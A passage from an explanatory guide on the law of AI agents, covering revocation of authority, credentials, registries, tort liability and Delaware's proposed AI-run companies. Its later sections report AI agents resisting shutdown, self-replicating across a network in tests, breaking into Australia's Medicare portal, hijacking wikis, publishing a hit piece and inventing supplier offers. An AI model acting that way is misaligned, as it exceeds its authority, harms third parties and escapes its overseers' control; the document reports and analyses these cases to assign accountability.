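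The 10:05 order falls under section 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law. Ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the power still exists. An English court reached a similar result in *Drew v Nunn* (1879). A husband had let a tradesman believe his wife could buy on his credit. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but she kept buying. The husband had to pay because the tradesman had no notice of the insanity.

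The result is much the same if the AI agent is only a tool. The retailer then has no legal agent to dismiss, but a supplier who has read the notice can't reasonably treat the next message from the software as the retailer's own order.

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act protects outsiders even more. Under section 110, a revocation has no effect on someone who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of it. If the retailer's owner revokes her sister's power of attorney by letter and the bank hasn't opened it, the sister's next withdrawal may still bind the owner. The owner should ask the bank to acknowledge the letter.

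Two other rules in Section 110 are useful for managing credentials. A power of attorney doesn't lapse just because it is old, and a new one doesn't cancel an old one unless it says so. NCCUSL wanted to let people give one legal agent broad authority and another a narrow task without accidentally revoking the first appointment. Software credentials can overlap in the same way. If the manager issues a credential with a $2,000 limit but forgets to cancel the earlier $5,000 one, the AI agent can still present the earlier one.

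### Sending the revocation to every supplier

An AI agent can place several orders while a manager writes emails. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, would deliver the notice automatically. It builds on their registry that ties each AI system to an identified legal person. If the retailer and its suppliers all used AULA, a revocation would work like this:

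1. The manager withdraws the authority on the "control plane", a system that holds the AI agent's legal documents and current status.
2. The control plane sends the revocation to the AI agent's "legal interlock", a checkpoint that compares each act with those documents before it takes effect. The checkpoint refuses all further orders.
3. Every credential derived from the AI agent's own becomes invalid, including those of its helpers.
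4. A shared network carries the revocation to the suppliers' checkpoints, which refuse any order that arrives under a cancelled credential.
5. The registry records the change afterwards.

A log records when the manager revoked the authority, when each supplier received notice, which orders the checkpoints refused and when the software stopped. In a dispute over the 10:05 order, both sides could then see whether the supplier had received the notice.

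Under AULA, if a supplier accepts an order before the revocation arrives, its contract with the retailer decides who bears any loss. The contract can also provide that the supplier has notice from the moment the system records the revocation. That would be harsh on the supplier, who could lose money on an order it had no way of knowing was unauthorised. It would be fairer to count notice from the moment the revocation reaches the supplier's checkpoint and leave earlier losses with the retailer, which chose the software.

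A supplier without such a contract is harder to bind. Blycha and colleagues accept that legislation would have to determine whether a registry entry counts as notice to everyone else.

A revocation can come from the manager or be triggered by an expired document, a breach of contract, an unauthorised update through learning or an unregistered copy. But AULA enforces any notice or remedy period in the contract before the revocation takes effect. Two weeks is a reasonable time to correct a late payment but too long to let an AI agent keep ordering unwanted chairs, so the retailer should keep a right to suspend the agent immediately. If a sudden stop would cause serious loss, AULA can narrow the agent's powers instead, for example by letting the retailer's agent track deliveries but not place orders.

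AULA is still mainly a design. Simulations at a supercomputing facility are comparing AI agents under a version of AULA with agents under ordinary controls, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet published results. They have also not finished specifying the protocol suppliers would use to check an AI agent's authority, including the rules for revoking it. They call their strongest statements about preventing failures "design claims" and say these still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. That analysis would have to cover a checkpoint that falsifies its own records and a control plane that is malicious or offline.

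The retailer can already use its supply agreements to set an address for revocation notices, require an automatic acknowledgement, and establish who pays for orders accepted before the notice arrives.

### Short-lived credentials, revocation lists and registers

Suppliers can learn that a power has ended in several other ways.

| Method | How the supplier finds out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
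| Short-lived credential | The credential expires unless the issuer renews it | The AI agent can use it until then |
| Revocation list | The supplier checks a list of cancelled credentials before accepting an order | The list may be out of date or unavailable |
| Public register | The supplier looks up the AI agent and its principal | An entry may not show the agent's current powers, or prove that this agent sent the order |

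Short-lived credentials are the most reliable of the three because they work even if no message reaches the supplier, which is why AULA uses them as a fallback. A revocation list works faster, and the delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose include an address for checking one. But if the list is offline, the supplier must either accept the order without checking or refuse it. The supply agreement should settle in advance what happens then, perhaps by letting the supplier accept orders under $500 and hold the rest.

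Estonia has gone furthest towards a public register of AI agents. In June 2026, its prime minister backed a plan for "AI ID codes". According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), users should be able to restrict an AI agent to viewing data, preparing a document or acting within a financial limit. In September, Liina Vahtras, who is now Estonia's economy and industry minister, wrote in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (2026) about what a registration framework could look like. On 12 November, the cabinet approved a bill she presented, which would amend the Public Information Act to let people register a code for an AI agent (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026).

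The code would link the AI agent to a person in a shared register, where authorities could check whom it acts for. The government first planned to let companies register AI agents too, and to let each person register several. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that it later narrowed the first stage to one AI agent per individual. If the furniture retailer were in Estonia, it couldn't register its purchasing agent during the first stage.

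Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told the public broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an AI agent secure. He said the agent would also need ways to prove its identity and sign, at a level comparable to Estonia's ID card. His objection also applies to revocation, because marking an agent's code as cancelled achieves little if the agent can present somebody else's code and the supplier can't tell the difference.

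Estonia also has older systems that may suit revocation better than a code that only identifies the person behind the software. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) argues that the country's plan would extend its existing arrangements for delegated authority without giving AI agents new rights or personhood, and that headlines about legal rights for bots misread it. One such arrangement is Pääsuke, a service for managing and checking who may represent whom. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from the state's Information System Authority (RIA), describes Pääsuke as part of the foundation for AI agents but says that their use requires further agreements. If Estonia added AI agents to Pääsuke, a person could withdraw a power once and every connected service could check the change.

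Blycha and colleagues discuss a more demanding proposal from the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, which has three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an AI agent an identifier, the next level records its function and who is responsible for it, and full registration adds a surety bond. The bond could give a supplier some money to claim if the principal had disappeared, though it wouldn't make news of a revocation reach the supplier any sooner.

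### How much an AI agent can spend after revocation

The retailer's potential loss depends partly on how long a credential lasts. Suppose the ordering system allows one order of up to $5,000 every ten minutes, and the manager withdraws the delegation just after the AI agent has renewed its credential. Nobody stops the software or the ordering system, and suppliers accept the credential until it expires.

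The exposure is $5,000 for each order the agent can still place, up to what remains of the $40,000 limit.

| Credential lasts | Left of the $40,000 limit | Orders before it expires | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | $40,000 | Six of $5,000 | $30,000 |
| 60 minutes | $18,000 | Three of $5,000 and one of $3,000 | $18,000 |
| 5 minutes | $18,000 | One of $5,000 | $5,000 |

These sums are the worst case. On average, a credential has half its lifetime left when someone revokes it. The retailer's other rules may also reduce the exposure. Under its seven-day rule, for example, the AI agent needs six suppliers to reach $30,000. If only four are approved, it can order at most $20,000 of goods. The sums also measure orders, and the shop's losses may be smaller because it can sell the chairs it didn't want.

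The calculation depends on limits that the AI agent cannot bypass. If a thief copies the credential and contacts suppliers directly, the order rate and the $40,000 limit in the retailer's system will not restrict him. The system must also enforce the rate as a minimum gap between orders. If it only counts orders per hour, the AI agent can place all six within a minute, and a five-minute credential would still allow $30,000 in orders.

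Five-minute credentials need 96 renewals in an eight-hour day, and ordering stops if the issuer is down for more than five minutes. This is less of a problem for a furniture shop, which can wait an hour for chairs, than for a hospital ordering blood. The manager must also make sure that her revocation stops the renewals, because the short lifetime gives no protection if a forgotten program keeps renewing the credential.

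### Powers that a contract makes irrevocable

A principal can ordinarily revoke a legal agent's authority even after promising not to, although she may owe damages for breaking the promise. Suppose the retailer has agreed with its AI provider to use the purchasing agent for two years. The retailer can still withdraw the agent's authority after two months, much as Hohfeld's landowner could sell despite his promise, but it may have to pay the remaining fees.

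The rule is different for a power that secures someone else's interest. A bank might lend the retailer $30,000 and receive the power to sell the retailer's delivery van if repayments stop. The retailer can't cancel that power just before a default, because the power protects the bank. Lawyers call this a power coupled with an interest or a power given as security, and it normally ends when the retailer repays the loan. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act excludes these powers, so its rules on revocation don't apply to them.

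An AI agent can't hold such a power for its own benefit, because it can't own a debt or any other interest that needs protection. But a lender can use software to exercise its own power. If the bank's AI agent decides that the retailer has defaulted and lists the van for sale, the retailer can't revoke the agent's authority, because that authority comes from the bank. The retailer would have to persuade the bank, repay the loan or go to court. Before signing the loan agreement, the retailer should ask for a term that requires a named bank employee to confirm any default and give several days' notice before a sale.

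### Blockchain code and wallet keys

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, that makes transfers when certain conditions hold. Suppose the retailer deposits $10,000 in one that pays a supplier $1,000 whenever the AI agent signs a message confirming a delivery. The program can check the agent's signature but not its legal authority. If the manager revokes that authority but leaves the agent's signing key working, the program will keep paying for each delivery the agent confirms until the money runs out.

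Whether the retailer can stop the payments depends on how the programmer wrote the code. Some smart contracts let a named person pause them or replace an authorised key, while others allow no changes. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit considered unalterable smart contracts belonging to Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency. It held that the Treasury could not sanction them as property because nobody could own or control them. The court also noted that the contracts remained available to anyone with an internet connection despite the sanctions.

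The retailer may still be able to sue a supplier who kept payments after learning of the revocation. A judge can order the supplier, but not the program, to return the money. The retailer should avoid depositing money in a smart contract unless it has a pause function, an end date and a way to recover what is left.

A crypto wallet poses a different problem if only the AI agent has the keys. Revocation makes any further payment unauthorised, but the retailer cannot move the money itself. If the manager shuts down the software and deletes its files, she may destroy the only copy of the keys, and nobody will be able to move the money again. She should instead disconnect the computer from the internet, preserve its storage and have a specialist try to recover the keys. This may fail, so the retailer should keep no more in such a wallet than it can afford to lose.

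### When the principal dies or loses capacity

Software cannot detect that its user has died unless someone tells it or it finds the news in her email. Suppose the retailer's owner has an accident and can no longer manage her affairs. She has given her sister a power of attorney, and the sister uses an AI agent to pay the bills. The sister's authority normally continues under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, because NCCUSL assumed that most people want to avoid a court-appointed guardian.

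If a court appoints a guardian or conservator anyway, section 108 makes the sister accountable to that person as well as to the owner. Her authority continues unless the court limits, suspends or ends it. An earlier uniform act let the appointee revoke a power of attorney as the owner could. The commissioners changed this partly to discourage relatives from seeking guardianship just to take control from the person the owner chose. A relative who objects to the sister's use of the AI agent must therefore go to court.

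The sister's authority ends when the owner dies, but section 110 protects acts done in good faith before anyone involved knows of the death. If the owner dies at 2 a.m. and the AI agent pays her electricity bill at 3 a.m., the payment probably binds her estate. Once the sister learns of the death, she must stop the software. A later payment may still bind the estate if the company that accepts it doesn't know of the death.

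An AI agent that the owner set up herself, without involving her sister, is harder to deal with. The Act's default on incapacity doesn't cover it, because software can't be an agent under the Act. A court might treat each purchase as part of an instruction the owner gave while she was well. That is plausible for a monthly bill, but much less so for a sofa the software chose six months later.

AULA's "call-home" clause is a partial answer. It requires an AI system to contact the control plane at set intervals and ends the system's authority if it is too late. But an AI agent can contact a server on schedule while its user lies unconscious in hospital. A check on the user would work better. The user could set the software to suspend everything except a short list of regular payments unless she, or someone she names, confirms every 30 days that it should continue.

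The retailer's purchasing manager signed the delegation on the company's behalf, so the AI agent keeps its authority when she resigns. But its credentials may be tied to her personal login, and its alerts may go to an inbox nobody reads. The retailer should transfer the delegation to her successor before closing her account. A similar problem arises when a company dissolves, because dissolution does not switch off the software, even for the AI-run companies in Delaware's draft bill.

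### Copies and helpers that keep running

If an AI agent has created sub-agents, or someone has copied it to a second server for testing, stopping the original leaves the others running. Blycha and colleagues cite the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who notes that an AI agent may resist a shutdown and that stopping it may mean dealing with each of its sub-agents separately.

AULA makes every helper's credential depend on the original one, so a single revocation cancels them all. A copy made without permission would have no credential of its own. If it presented a copy of the original agent's credential, a supplier would refuse it once the revocation arrived or the credential expired. Revocation doesn't stop the copy from running, and it doesn't protect against a supplier that never checks credentials. Preventing the copy from breaking into a computer remains a job for ordinary network security.

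Blycha and colleagues also describe tests by Anthropic's researchers of whether AI models could replicate themselves. In four of five trials, an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a network. The researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into, so the result shows what a model may do once it has access. The tests didn't measure how often a model would get into a well-protected company's network. A furniture retailer is far more likely to find an old copy that a contractor forgot to delete, or one that came back when someone restored a server from a backup.

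The retailer should keep a list of every place where its AI agent runs and give each copy a separate credential, so that the manager can tell from the log which copy placed an order. After a revocation, an employee should arrange with each supplier to test the old credential by trying to place a small order. If a supplier accepts the order, the manager knows to call that supplier before a forgotten copy orders anything else.

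## Who pays when an AI agent does harm

Revoking an AI agent's power prevents further losses, but it doesn't compensate anyone the agent has already hurt. A supplier can usually rely on its contract with the retailer, but a stranger has no contract and must use tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs such as carelessness and defamation.

Suppose the furniture retailer's AI agent books a delivery of tables for an evening when the warehouse is closed. The driver asks what to do, and the agent tells him to leave the pallet on the pavement. A passer-by trips over it in the dark and breaks her wrist. She can't sue the software, but she may have a claim against the delivery company for its driver's carelessness. There are also three ways she might claim against the companies behind the agent.

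| Claim | Against | What she must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The retailer | It failed to take reasonable care in choosing, setting up or supervising the software, and this caused a foreseeable injury | The retailer may have been careful |
| Vicarious liability | The retailer | Someone working for it wrongfully injured her in the course of the job | Software is not an employee |
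| Product liability | The developer | The software was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The developer holds most of the evidence |

### Negligence in choosing and supervising software

California generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of a bill on AI. The passer-by's claim under this rule would depend on whether people at the retailer had taken ordinary care, for example by testing the AI agent, restricting deliveries to opening hours or giving drivers a number to call.

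Agency law has a similar rule for human agents. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, cited in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a principal is liable if its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent causes harm. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy or supervise AI agents.

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether this limit suits software that behaves unpredictably. The limit could reward a company for using erratic software. But the passer-by doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact message to the driver. A badly placed delivery is an ordinary hazard, and letting software known to be unpredictable direct deliveries unsupervised may itself be careless.

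The standard of care is also unsettled. The Restatement sets a higher standard for human agents with special skills, so a court might hold a specialist purchasing system to a higher standard than a general assistant. Kolt worries that large developers would then avoid building specialist systems and leave them to companies with fewer resources. The standard will probably also rise over time. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that conduct considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are established. The retailer should keep dated records of its tests so it can show what it knew at the time.

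### Liability without fault, as for an employee

If a human clerk had told the driver to leave the pallet there, the retailer would probably have to pay, even if it had trained and supervised the clerk perfectly. This is vicarious liability, which makes employers legally responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. An employee who disobeys instructions can still be acting in the course of her work.

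A court would have to extend this rule to cover an AI agent, which owes no duty of care and so cannot commit a tort itself. It could ask whether the message would have been negligent if a clerk had sent it. The best argument for extending the rule is that a retailer that saves a clerk's wages by using an AI agent should still pay for the agent's mistakes. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with software.

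Copying agency law too closely, however, could let companies reduce their liability by controlling their software less. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a principal's liability for an agent's torts depends on how much control the principal has. Basing liability on the decision to deploy the software would avoid this problem.

Treating an AI agent as only a tool hurts the retailer in contract law but helps it in tort, because the owner of a tool usually pays only if someone was careless.

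A company that supplies AI may also be liable as an agent of its customers. PYMNTS reports that a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. PYMNTS describes the software as the employers' agent, but the defendant was Workday, a company that can pay damages.

### Product liability for the developer

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was careful, but American courts often apply tests close to negligence to claims about design or warnings. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product, and they rarely award compensation for purely financial losses under product liability. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a product liability theory, according to PYMNTS.

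The passer-by would have to identify what was wrong with the software. One bad message among thousands may not prove a defective design, and the developer probably has the test results that could prove it.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) bars defendants from arguing that an AI agent acted on its own and that no company should answer for it. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, after final votes of 78 to 0 and 38 to 0 in the two chambers, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

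California's Civil Code section 1714.46 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers both the retailer and the developer. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the retailer could blame the driver or argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Courts will have to distinguish the foreseeability argument from the banned defense, which may be difficult when the harm was unforeseeable because the software acted autonomously.

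AB 316 creates no new claim, so the passer-by must still prove negligence or a defect. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) overstates the law's effect by presenting it as a guarantee of accountability. The law firm Baker Botts more accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

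The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives victims more help by expressly treating software as a product and not requiring proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Member states have until 9 December to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how its ability to keep learning after sale affects it. Several rules make the proof easier:

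- Once the victim has shown that her claim is plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But it cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract, and it remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

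The directive covers only human victims, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. A family may therefore have a claim if an AI agent deletes its photographs, but a retailer has none if the agent deletes its stock records. The directive also doesn't cover someone whose only loss is the money an agent spent on an unwanted desk.

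It also applies to manufacturers and suppliers, so a European shop that only uses an AI agent would usually face a negligence claim instead. However, a company that sells the software under its own name counts as the manufacturer.

The directive may help people whom a hacked AI agent injures. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, McCullagh argues that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable for a hijacked system only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. A hacker's crime can also break the chain of causation. McCullagh concludes that existing doctrines leave some victims without a remedy. Under the directive, a third party's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim must still establish a defect.

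### Whether the threat of liability works

Liability is also meant to prevent harm, and Kolt doubts that the usual ways of disciplining human agents will work on software.

A human buyer may work harder for a bonus, but an AI agent has no use for money unless developers train it to value money. That training would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt also argues that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which a bonus cannot fix.

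Monitoring is expensive when software acts faster than people can follow, and people may struggle to judge systems designed to outperform them. Other AI systems can monitor them but may fail in the same ways. Even good monitoring only identifies problems, which someone must then act on.

Enforcement also has less effect, because the threat of fines, prison or disgrace doesn't deter software. An agent's operator can shut it down, but this may be costly if the business depends on the agent.

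Liability can still deter harm if the threat reaches the people who deploy the software. A company, like an AI agent, cannot go to prison, but damages affect its owners and managers. The retailer would quickly restrict delivery times if it expected to pay for broken wrists. *Agents Aren't Agents* accepts that liability cannot discipline models directly, and proposes making service providers responsible for them.

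Kolt largely agrees that people should pay. He suggests dividing liability among developers, deployers and users according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The retailer knew when its warehouse closed, so it should be mostly responsible for the pallet. The developer is better placed to make an AI agent resist hidden instructions in catalogues.

The reply is weaker when the victim cannot find the deployer or the deployer cannot pay. The same concern applies to the liability shield in Delaware's draft bill. *The Accountability Gap* (Jonas, 2026) describes an AI agent called MJ Rathbun that published a hit piece. Its anonymous operator had launched it as a "social experiment" to contribute to open-source scientific software, and denied ordering the piece or reviewing it before publication. Damages are unlikely to deter someone who expects to remain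 anonymous.

### When the law asks what someone intended

Suppose the retailer's AI agent falsely tells a supplier that a competitor has offered chairs at $38 each, and the supplier believes it and cuts its price. A human buyer who told this lie could be liable for fraud, which generally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and wanted the other person to rely on it. But no human at the retailer knew about the message.

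The supplier might instead sue for negligent misstatement, as Moffatt successfully did against Air Canada. It could also try to show that a person had a guilty state of mind. If the purchasing manager had seen the AI agent invent offers before and left it running, a court might find her reckless. But this approach would reward managers who avoid reading the log.

Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI agents by objective standards and ascribed intentions, so courts could infer purpose from conduct. This is a sensible way to decide who compensates the supplier, but it is harder to defend in criminal law, where it could punish someone who neither intended nor knew about the act. Delaware's draft bill for AI-run companies also contains a presumption of intent.

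Defamation law has a similar gap. In the United States, a private individual must generally prove at least negligence, and letting a bot publish unreviewed claims about named people may well be negligent. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Rathbun's operator could defend against such a claim by saying they hadn't read the piece.

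The July attack on Hugging Face raised the same question for criminal law. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the attack looks like a crime although nobody at OpenAI intended it. It asks whether the company was criminally reckless, since it had co-authored a paper predicting such behaviour. Knowing the risk would be strong evidence of recklessness, but recklessness may not be enough for a conviction because some hacking offences require intentional access.

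### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without a password.

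| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The AI agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
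| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public | 97 |

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of test and training runs, which may explain some of the first 54 days but does not explain why the company waited another 29 days to tell the victim. The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

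In another late disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged only after a press investigation that its agents had hijacked wiki sites, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

The harm seems to have been small. The portal mostly held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the AI agent accessed patient records or personal information. Albanese still promised legal consequences, and a government taskforce is considering responses. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called for OpenAI to be prosecuted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told the same publication that this would be very difficult, because prosecutors would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required intention or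 knowledge.

In a civil claim, Services Australia would not need to prove intent. It could argue that OpenAI was careless to give internet access to an agent without normal safeguards. If it sued in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from using the agent's autonomy as a defence. But the agency could probably claim only the cost of investigating and repairing the system, which is unlikely to matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. The EU directive would not help a government agency even in Europe, because it protects only human beings.

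Damages therefore do little to make companies report near misses. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, but may not require anything of the company whose software broke in. Australia's planned AI standards, due in 2027, may require AI companies to report such incidents. Until then, the furniture retailer should write a reporting deadline, such as 72 hours, into its contract and name a person the provider must phone.

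### Who can be sued for common kinds of harm

The table assumes that the retailer uses an AI agent from another company. Rules vary between countries and American states.

| Harm | Claims against the retailer | Claims against the provider or developer | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised order | The supplier can claim the price or damages if the order binds the retailer | The retailer can claim under its contract. The supplier may have a claim if the provider counts as the legal agent | Anyone who planted instructions that caused the order |
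| Data breach | People whose data leaked can sue over careless security, and in the EU under data protection law | The same people may sue over weak security or design if it contributed to the leak | The intruder, if anyone can identify him |
| Defamatory message | The person it defames can sue the retailer as publisher, but must usually prove some fault | A claim is possible but harder if the developer did not know about the message | An employee who requested the message or knowingly let it go out |

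The retailer may pay a victim and then try to recover the money from its provider. Suppose the retailer owes the victims of a data breach $60,000, and the provider's terms cap the provider's liability at one year's fees, which are $6,000. Even if the provider caused the whole breach, the retailer bears $54,000. The cap doesn't bind the victims, who can sue the provider directly if they have their own claim.

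### What insurance covers

General liability insurance typically covers bodily injury, property damage and some defamation claims. It would ordinarily cover the passer-by's broken wrist but not the cost of the unwanted chairs. Companies usually need a separate cyber policy for data breaches, and professional liability insurance for financial losses their services cause clients.

Many older policies don't mention AI, so policyholders can argue that they cover harm it causes. Some insurers are removing that ambiguity. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that adds the broadest of these to the retailer's policy could refuse to pay for the wrist injury, because the AI agent wrote the message to the driver. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures.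 In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected.

McCullagh suggests that legislators consider mandatory insurance, which would help victims of companies that cannot pay. It could also encourage companies to take care if insurers charged less for AI agents with tested limits and reliable logs. But insurers have few past claims to help them price the risk, and a compulsory policy full of exclusions would protect few people. Before the furniture retailer lets its AI agent write to drivers, it should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers injuries caused by a message no employee has read.

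## Putting the AI agent inside a company: Delaware's proposal

The furniture retailer is responsible for most of its AI agent's orders because the agent acts in the retailer's name and spends its money. The retailer could instead fund a separate company for the agent to run, and unpaid suppliers would claim against that company instead of the retailer. Officials in Delaware want to test this with a new kind of entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Other states are likely to watch the result because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered in Delaware (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

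The plan is a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). Chapter 80 would create a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules. Chapter 81 sets out how an AIC would work. During the trial, only those admitted to the sandbox could form an AIC.

### From memberless companies to the AIC

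In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how software might gain control of a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, ordinarily aren't liable for its debts. Someone forms an LLC with herself as the only member, adopts an operating agreement (the company's internal rules) that commits the LLC to following a program's decisions, and then resigns. As Bayern read some state statutes, the company could continue without any members, and the program could in effect hold property and make contracts through it.

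Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, saw this as a danger. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people would be greatest. A registered company would also let software trade without revealing that it was software. He doubted that governments could prevent such companies, because governments compete for company registrations and a company can move to a more permissive place.

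John Nay returned to the subject in a 2023 essay in the journal *Science*. The essay found no clear bar in several states' laws to a company run by an AI agent without a human in charge, according to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, a 2026 Fortune article by Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state. Nay now runs Norm Ai, a company that encodes law and regulation into AI systems and leads the partnership developing the AIC.

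Patibanda-Sanchez had been more doubtful about Delaware's own law. She told the state's AI Commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology. In July 2025, Delaware News (2025) announced a joint resolution in favour of a sandbox. The sandbox still needed legislation, which the commission was supposed to draft by January 2026 (Delaware News, 2025). The commission gave the work to a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025).

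The draft rules out Bayern's arrangement for AICs. An AIC must have exactly one member, it dissolves if it has none, and it can't be the member of another AIC. It also can't hide the software in the way LoPucki feared, because its name must include "AIC" or the full phrase, and its public certificate of formation must state that an AI agent manages it.

LoPucki's point about competition for registrations still applies. Taxes and fees from companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of entity would be a "huge benefit" to that income, according to Spotlight Delaware. Each AIC would pay the state $1,000 a year, and if an AIC became insolvent, the state would be paid that sum before other creditors.

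Laws on blockchain companies are the closest precedents. Several states recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, according to Quinn. Wyoming accepts decentralised autonomous organisations as LLCs, and the Marshall Islands gives them legal standing, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*. In a typical one, holders of digital tokens vote and code carries out the result. These laws show that legislators will let software run part of a company, but an AIC's manager would make the business decisions itself. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed going further, with a "non-human corporation" that needs no human owner, shareholder or director.

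### Who owns the property and who decides

Suppose the furniture retailer is a Delaware corporation and forms an AIC to buy its inventory. The retailer is the member and appoints its AI agent as manager. The AIC buys chairs from suppliers and resells them to the retailer.

| Matter | AI agent, as manager | AIC | Retailer, as member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs and money | Buys, sells and pays for the AIC | Owns them | Owns only its interest in the AIC |
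| Contracts | Makes them | Has the rights and duties | Is not a party |
| Operating agreement | Must follow it | Can enforce it | Can enforce it |
| Profits | May decide to pay them out | Pays them to the member | Receives them |
| Funding | None | Must stay adequately capitalised | Must provide it |

Under Delaware's proposal, the AI agent would own neither the company nor anything the company buys. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity. Section 81-206 binds the AI agent, the AIC and the member to the operating agreement, but lets only the AIC and the member enforce it. In Hohfeld's terms, the AI agent has powers without matching claims.

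Under Section 81-301, the manager "is an agent of the AIC". The draft avoids the usual objections that software can't consent to being a legal agent or pay for its mistakes, because the operating agreement applies even if the AI agent doesn't sign it, and the AIC has money to pay. The draft also counts an AI agent as a "person", but only when that word refers to the manager.

Under section 81-405, the member owes the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. The draft does not expressly impose these duties on the AI agent, which must follow the operating agreement and the statute. If the AI agent favours chairs that earn its developer a commission, the AIC would need a claim against the developer.

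Unlike the balance of a capped sub-account, an AIC's money also isn't available to pay the retailer's other creditors. A creditor with a judgment against the retailer can only ask a court to redirect any profits the AIC would pay the retailer, or eventually to sell the retailer's interest in the AIC. This separation is less useful if the retailer goes bankrupt, because Section 81-401 then ends the retailer's membership, and an AIC without a member has to dissolve.

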